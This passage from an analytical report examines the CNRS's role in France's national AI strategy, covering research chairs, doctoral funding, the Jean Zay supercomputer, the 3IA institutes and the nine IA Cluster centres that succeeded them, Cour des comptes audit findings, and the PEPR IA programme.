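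Hosting a chair also did not give the CNRS control over it. The researcher designed the project, the jury chose it, and the ANR and the co-funders paid. The CNRS contributed part of the laboratory's staff, equipment and reputation, which it had paid for long before 2018. This mattered, since the jury could hardly have picked these researchers without the work they had already done there. But the figure is weak evidence about Petit's policy, because the winners would have been in the same units whoever headed the CNRS.

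The CNRS's high share is also weak evidence of disciplinary breadth. Most large French computer science laboratories are joint units with the CNRS, so its share would probably be high even if it did only computer science. A better test would be how many of the 27 projects involved a second discipline, and whether the CNRS brought the partners together.

### Doctoral students

The strategy aimed to double the number of AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year. In its *Call for programmes* (2019), open from 18 June to 13 September, the ANR offered to co-fund 200 doctoral contracts outside the four institutes. Only institutions that award doctorates could apply, which excluded the CNRS, although doctoral students often do their research in its joint units.

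About 30 institutions requested a total of 457 doctoral places, with one requesting 50. The ANR selected 22 institutions and raised the number of doctoral contracts to 274. It had set aside around 20 million euros, and the institutions had to find other funders for the rest. They could recruit until 2022.

About a hundred more places came through CIFRE, an older scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student who works with a public laboratory. The national association for research and technology, ANRT, manages it. For example, PRAIRIE's scientific director and a Valeo researcher supervised a CIFRE student at Valeo who developed ways to find objects in photographs with less manual labelling.

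The strategy probably fell short of doubling the yearly number of doctoral students, unless other sources of funding grew too. Spread over three years of recruitment, the 274 contracts and 100 CIFRE places make about 125 a year, half of the extra 250 needed. The institutes would have had to supply the other half. Inria estimated that they funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs in four years, or just under 125 a year. The strategy could have come close to its target only if almost all of these were doctoral students and none would have found funding anyway, but some were postdocs.

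### Jean Zay

The CNRS had its clearest operational role in computing. GENCI bought the Jean Zay supercomputer in January 2019, and the CNRS runs it at IDRIS. The first version had 1,528 nodes for conventional scientific computing. Another 261 nodes had four graphics processors each, for a total of 1,044 graphics processors, which AI researchers need to train neural networks (CNRS).

The government called the supercomputer the second most powerful in Europe for AI. It was fast by French standards, but the Cour des comptes puts its original capacity at 16 petaflops, against 25 for Switzerland's Piz Daint and 200 for Summit in the United States. GENCI extended the machine twice in 2020 and again in June 2022, when it reached 37 petaflops. Each time, researchers requested more computing time than was available.

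GENCI usually allocates time on its machines through calls for projects twice a year. This suits physicists planning long simulations, but not AI teams that need to try an idea next week. On 1 October 2019, GENCI therefore opened Dynamic Access, a quicker procedure that lets AI researchers apply throughout the year. The December newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019) advertised the machine as free and available around the clock. Companies can use it too. Most users pay nothing because they do open research, meaning that they publish their results, and the price for others is low.

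The CNRS and Inria coordinated a network of engineers, at Jean Zay and in four regional centres, who helped users adapt their programs, including scientists who had never trained a neural network. The best-known product of Jean Zay is BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained there in 2022. The Cour des comptes judged BLOOM about as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but noted that nobody in France brought together the companies and money to turn it into something like ChatGPT.

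The Jean Zay supercomputer served researchers throughout France, whether or not they belonged to an institute, so it suited a national body like the CNRS better than the chairs did. But even here the CNRS shared control with GENCI, which owned the machine and set the access rules.

### A national body in regional institutes

The CNRS became a partner in all four institutes largely because it has joint units in every major French university city. An AI institute in Toulouse or Grenoble could hardly have operated without these units. The CNRS would probably have been a partner in Lille or Lyon too if the jury had chosen them.

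The design of the institutes made less use of the CNRS's national reach. Each institute had to be based on one campus, raise money from nearby companies and authorities, and find its doctors, lawyers or sociologists locally. A CNRS linguist in Nancy might have been the ideal colleague for a team in Grenoble, but the call for proposals gave MIAI, the Grenoble institute, little reason to look that far.

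The rules also favoured universities as leaders, because an institute had to double its student numbers and the CNRS doesn't run degree courses. But this wasn't decisive, since Inria doesn't run degree courses either and it led PRAIRIE.

The CNRS had to use its own tools to connect researchers across the country. It ran four national research networks related to AI, on reasoning and learning, images and signals, large scientific datasets, and human language. In the winter of 2019, its mission for interdisciplinary projects also held a call on the scientific and social issues of AI, with a deadline of 17 January 2020.

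## What became of the institutes and of the CNRS's claim to breadth?

The four institutes signed their agreements with the State in the summer of 2020, more than a year after the jury had chosen them, and the Cour des comptes dates their real beginning to 2021. By then some of the research plans they had written in 2018 risked going out of date. They had only four years of funding. In November 2021 the government announced a successor programme, the IA Cluster, but the ANR did not open the call until June 2023, and the State committed the first money in November 2024.

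In the meantime the institutes couldn't plan far ahead. In *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, the deputy Philippe Pradal asked the research minister about the future of the Nice institute, whose funding after December 2023 was uncertain. The State eventually provided temporary funding to cover the gap.

### From four sites to nine

According to *IA Cluster*, the ANR's account of the process, the agency ran the competition in two rounds. One was reserved for the four existing institutes, which went straight to a full application. Everyone else had to send a letter of intent first. Sixteen groups did so, and eight of them reached the full application stage.

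Stuart Russell, who had sat on the 2018 jury, and Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing co-chaired the committee of 16 that judged the bids. Nobody on the 2018 jury had worked for a French institution, but nine members of this committee had posts in France. One member worked for Thales and another for the University of Strasbourg, both of which were involved in winning bids. The ANR's rules barred members with a conflict of interest from seeing the file or taking part in the discussion.

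After the hearings in October 2023, the committee approved two of the four existing institutes and told the other two to rework their plans, which it accepted in December. In January 2024 it approved three of the eight new candidates, rejected three and sent two back for revision. The State then cut the budget to 360 million euros, from 500 million according to the ANR or 450 million according to the Cour des comptes, and shortened the funding period from seven years to five. All the remaining candidates had to adjust their projects, and the prime minister signed the decision on 4 November 2024, almost 17 months after the call opened.

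All four institutes survived, and five sites joined them. The lead bodies listed below are taken from the ANR, and the funding figures from the Cour des comptes.

| Centre | Lead body | Before 2023 | State grant (million euros) | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Université PSL | 3IA institute | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Université Grenoble Alpes | 3IA institute | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Existing centre, no 3IA label | 70 | 43% |
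| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | Existing centre, no 3IA label | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | New | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | Existing centre, no 3IA label | 20 | 220% |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | 3IA institute | 20 | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Université Côte d'Azur | 3IA institute | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | New | 20 | 45% |

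The old institutes received 185 million euros, just over half the total, in very unequal amounts. PRAIRIE receives 15 million euros a year, while Toulouse and Nice receive 4 million each, slightly less than they would have had from an equal share of the first programme's State money. Paris-Saclay, whose exclusion in 2019 the Cour des comptes found questionable, was selected this time and received one of the smallest grants.

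Companies had to contribute at least 20 per cent, and the Cour des comptes considers it a success that most sites went well above this. The percentages must be relative to the State grant, since two of them exceed 100. On that reading, companies promised about 210 million euros, more than two fifths of it to Paris-Saclay and Nice. Only those two sites would have met the standard of the first programme, which expected companies to contribute about as much as the State. Companies pledged 44 million euros at Nice, but by the end of 2021 they had signed contracts for a third of that.

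Some of the companies that support the centres are from the United States and China, the two countries Petit had warned about. Facebook's French subsidiary still supports PRAIRIE, its parent company Meta supports the Sorbonne centre, and China's Huawei supports MIAI.

Universities or groups of schools now lead all nine centres, including PRAIRIE, which started under Inria and moved to PSL. The Cour des comptes supports this arrangement because it thinks only a university can combine research, degree courses and local business links. The CNRS again leads none, although the committee considered research bodies' support when it assessed a bid.

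### What the auditors found

The strategy's cost is hard to establish. The Cour des comptes found that officials had great difficulty reconstructing the budget of the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and could not establish any reliable figure for private money. It estimated that the State committed just under 1.3 billion euros of the 1.5 billion planned. The national AI coordinator, in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024), gave 1.85 billion for the same period. The gap probably comes from general funding programmes, since the auditors had trouble working out how much of that money went to AI. The Sénat, Parliament's upper house, put the strategy's cost at 2.4 billion euros, which matches the auditors' figures for the first two phases together.

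Research received 588 million euros instead of the planned 445 million. Support for the economy received 114 million of its 390 million. None of the 128 million set aside for higher education below the doctorate was spent.

That last figure supports the recollection of Thierry Coulhon, a former adviser to Macron, who said in 2025 that training had been the hard part of the 2018 plan. The institutes did train people, more than 13,000 a year by Inria's estimate, but without the separate programme that the government had promised. The State also cancelled a 77-million-euro national research programme on digital technology in education after two years of preparation.

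The nine centres now have the task of raising the number of people they train each year from 39,200 in 2023 to 101,600 in 2030:

- at bachelor's level, from 9,000 to 34,000;
- at master's level, from 21,000 to 45,000;
- at doctoral level, from 2,200 to 3,600;
- in continuing education, from 7,000 to 19,000.

The doctoral figures can't be compared with the 2018 target of 500 AI doctorates a year. They are so much higher that they probably include everyone enrolled or are based on a much wider definition of AI.

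The auditors doubt that the centres can keep up this teaching. Five-year grants mostly pay for temporary staff, and a university can't build a lasting degree course on lecturers whose contracts run out. A 40-million-euro scheme for chairs tied to permanent posts was meant to help, but the government postponed it to the third phase, which began in 2025. Recruitment from abroad also fell short, which some of those involved blamed on salaries.

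The Cour des comptes had concluded in an earlier audit, in April 2023, that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind. That is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what French laboratories would have done without the strategy. In its later audit, the court cites international rankings. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The new centres can't explain much of that rise, because their first money arrived midway through the period and the index also covers much besides research. A second ranking, from Stanford, is more relevant. It placed France fifth in research, training and infrastructure in 2021 and third in 2023.

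Counts of AI researchers don't help much. The research ministry counted more than 5,000 in France in 2018. The Cour des comptes later counted more than 4,000, the third-highest number in the world. French AI research is very unlikely to have shrunk by a fifth, so the two counts must have used different definitions.

The Cour des comptes considers four of the seven recommendations in the 2023 audit carried out, two partly carried out and one ignored. The ignored recommendation was to work out how many teachers and researchers with AI training the country would need. The government also launched the second and third phases without thoroughly evaluating what came before. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Antoine Valentin later put the audit to the government and contrasted it with official claims that France was a first-rank AI power.

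### AI in the CNRS's own policy

The CNRS's objectives contract made AI both a priority within computer science, for questions such as reliability, energy use and explaining a system's decisions, and one of six societal challenges. The AI challenge was meant to involve every discipline in studying how AI changes science, organisations and society. The contract for 2024–2028 added "Generative AI for Science".

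The main instrument for the second purpose is the AISSAI centre, whose name stands for "AI for Science, Science for AI". The CNRS's 2026 brochure on AI dates it to 2022, though the centre's own pages also give 2021. Jalal Fadili, a professor at an engineering school in Caen, directs it. AISSAI organises terms devoted to one theme, invites researchers from abroad and runs a programme of fellowships. Its themes have included:

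- AI and statistical physics, which studies how large numbers of particles behave together;
- methods for finding out what causes what from data;
- AI in particle physics;
- the digital humanities.

AI and the other sciences are supposed to help each other. A particle physicist can use a neural network to sort collisions, and a statistical physicist can help explain why networks with huge numbers of adjustable parameters learn at all. The second kind of help is more relevant to Petit's argument, because a company that only wants a working product has less reason to fund it.

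AISSAI brings people together, but they also need someone to write the code. The CNRS's network of engineers now has 20 members, seven of whom support users of Jean Zay. It has given in-depth help to 86 research projects since 2021. Even if every project had come from a different CNRS unit, fewer than one unit in ten would have benefited. The Cour des comptes adds that delays in arranging the engineers' long-term funding caused problems for the staff.

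The CNRS also supports research networks on subjects such as language and images, and since 2019 its list has grown to include one on AI in materials science and one on statistical ecology. A grant scheme called AI Rising Talents gives early-career researchers four years to build their own programme and is open to people from other fields who have made advances with AI.

### PEPR IA

PEPR IA, which the CNRS leads with Inria and the CEA, has 73 million euros over six years for nine projects and more than 50 teams. By June 2025 the State had paid out 25 million. The Cour des comptes reports that the programme had involved 150 researchers, recruited 150 doctoral students and had nearly 90 papers accepted at conferences, two thirds of them leading ones. This is a good start for a programme that received its first money in October 2023, although accepted papers are weak evidence of whether the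 work will matter.

Its subjects are a poor match for what Petit said at the launch, where he called AI the point at which all disciplines meet. The programme covers:

- frugal and embedded AI, which has to run on little energy or inside devices such as cars;
- trustworthy and distributed AI;
- the mathematical foundations of AI.

These problems are worth solving, but they are mostly for computer scientists, mathematicians and chip designers. Inria and the CEA could have done much of the work without a body as broad as the CNRS, which also employs sociologists and chemists.

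The programme's planners also missed the rise of generative AI, the biggest change in their field. They began work in late 2021 and consulted widely among scientists, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority. By the end of 2022, researchers had trained BLOOM on Jean Zay and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The breadth of the consultation did not prevent the omission, because the scientists shared the same blind spot.

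### How strong is the case for breadth?

The CNRS claims that its national presence and wide range of subjects make it central to the strategy's research. As evidence, it says, without giving a figure, that joint units host most of the people who benefit from the engineers' network, the IA Clusters and the doctoral programmes. The claim is probably true, but like the CNRS's share of the national chairs, it reflects how common joint units are in computer science.

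The brochure's map shows the nine centres and about fifty laboratories working on AI, from Brest to Nice. It confirms the CNRS's geographical reach, including in cities without a centre, such as Bordeaux and Montpellier. Nearly all of the laboratories belong to computing, mathematics or engineering, with a few exceptions such as a brain research institute in Paris and a physics laboratory in Lyon. The CNRS's computer science institute produced the map and may have left out chemists and linguists who use AI, so the map neither proves that other disciplines are missing nor supports a claim that the CNRS covers them.

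Individual researchers are better evidence of the CNRS's breadth. Laure Blanc-Féraud, a CNRS researcher in Nice, combines generative AI with physics to reconstruct microscope images beyond the normal limit on resolution, so that biologists can see moving structures inside cells in three dimensions. Gabriel Peyré, a CNRS mathematician in Paris, applies the mathematics of neural networks to genomics to follow how cells change over time.

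Ideas have also moved in the other direction, as in the work of Stéphane Mallat, who won the CNRS's gold medal in 2025. He is known for his work on wavelets, which break a signal down into short waves of different sizes and are used in the JPEG 2000 image format. He noticed that the first steps in a neural network amount to a wavelet transform. Neurophysiologists had found something similar in the first areas of the visual cortex and in the inner ear. Mallat uses such clues to develop a mathematical theory of why neural networks succeed.

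All three show that combining disciplines is useful, but not that one employer has to cover them all. Blanc-Féraud holds a chair at the Nice institute, Peyré is deputy scientific director at PRAIRIE, and Mallat is a professor at the Collège de France who works in a joint unit. The new centres have also found other disciplines locally, as Villani hoped. Hi! PARIS gets its economics and management from the business school HEC, and the Sorbonne centre works on law, ethics and health. The call explicitly rewarded such combinations.

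Breadth may worsen the problems with AI in science. Sarah Cohen-Boulakia, a computer scientist at Paris-Saclay, warns that too many results obtained with AI are hard to reproduce. A chemist who borrows a model without understanding its weaknesses can easily produce more such results. If the CNRS wants AI in every discipline, it will need many more people than 20 engineers to check this work.

The CNRS's breadth should also help with the social side of AI. Serena Villata, a CNRS researcher, co-chaired a 2026 commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities, which shows that CNRS researchers contribute to work on AI's social risks. Because she is a computer scientist, her role is weaker evidence that the sociologists and lawyers in other institutes do so too.

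In its 2025 audit, eight years after Petit made his case, the Cour des comptes treated the CNRS mainly as the operator of a supercomputer. It listed the bodies responsible for carrying out each of its ten recommendations. Inria appears in nine of the lists and the CNRS in one, on computing power. One recommendation is to spread AI through every field of research, which is what Petit thought the CNRS was made for. The auditors addressed it to the ministries and Inria. Inria's prominence partly reflects its official job as coordinator, which the government renewed in April 2024 and extended to higher education.

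### A new head for the CNRS

The physicist Thierry Dauxois, a former vice-president for research at the ENS de Lyon, took over as head of the CNRS on 10 June 2026 (Lamy, 2026, *Un ancien cadre de l'ENS Lyon prend la tête du CNRS*). In an early interview with the CNRS, he called investment in science the most rational way to prepare for the future. Petit used to make much the same general case for research funding.

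Dauxois's plans for the organisation could affect AI more directly. In September, Clavey (2026) reported in *Maths, informatique et astronomie* that he wanted to reduce the number of CNRS institutes, with mathematics, computer science and astronomy among the fields concerned. The computer science institute manages the engineers' network, coordinates AI policy for the whole CNRS and includes AISSAI as one of its units. Merging it with mathematics would suit research on the theory of neural networks, where the two fields already overlap, but would do less for chemists and historians, who would still be in other institutes. Dauxois's proposal would change the institutes themselves, whereas Petit used temporary teams and special calls to try to get researchers working across them.
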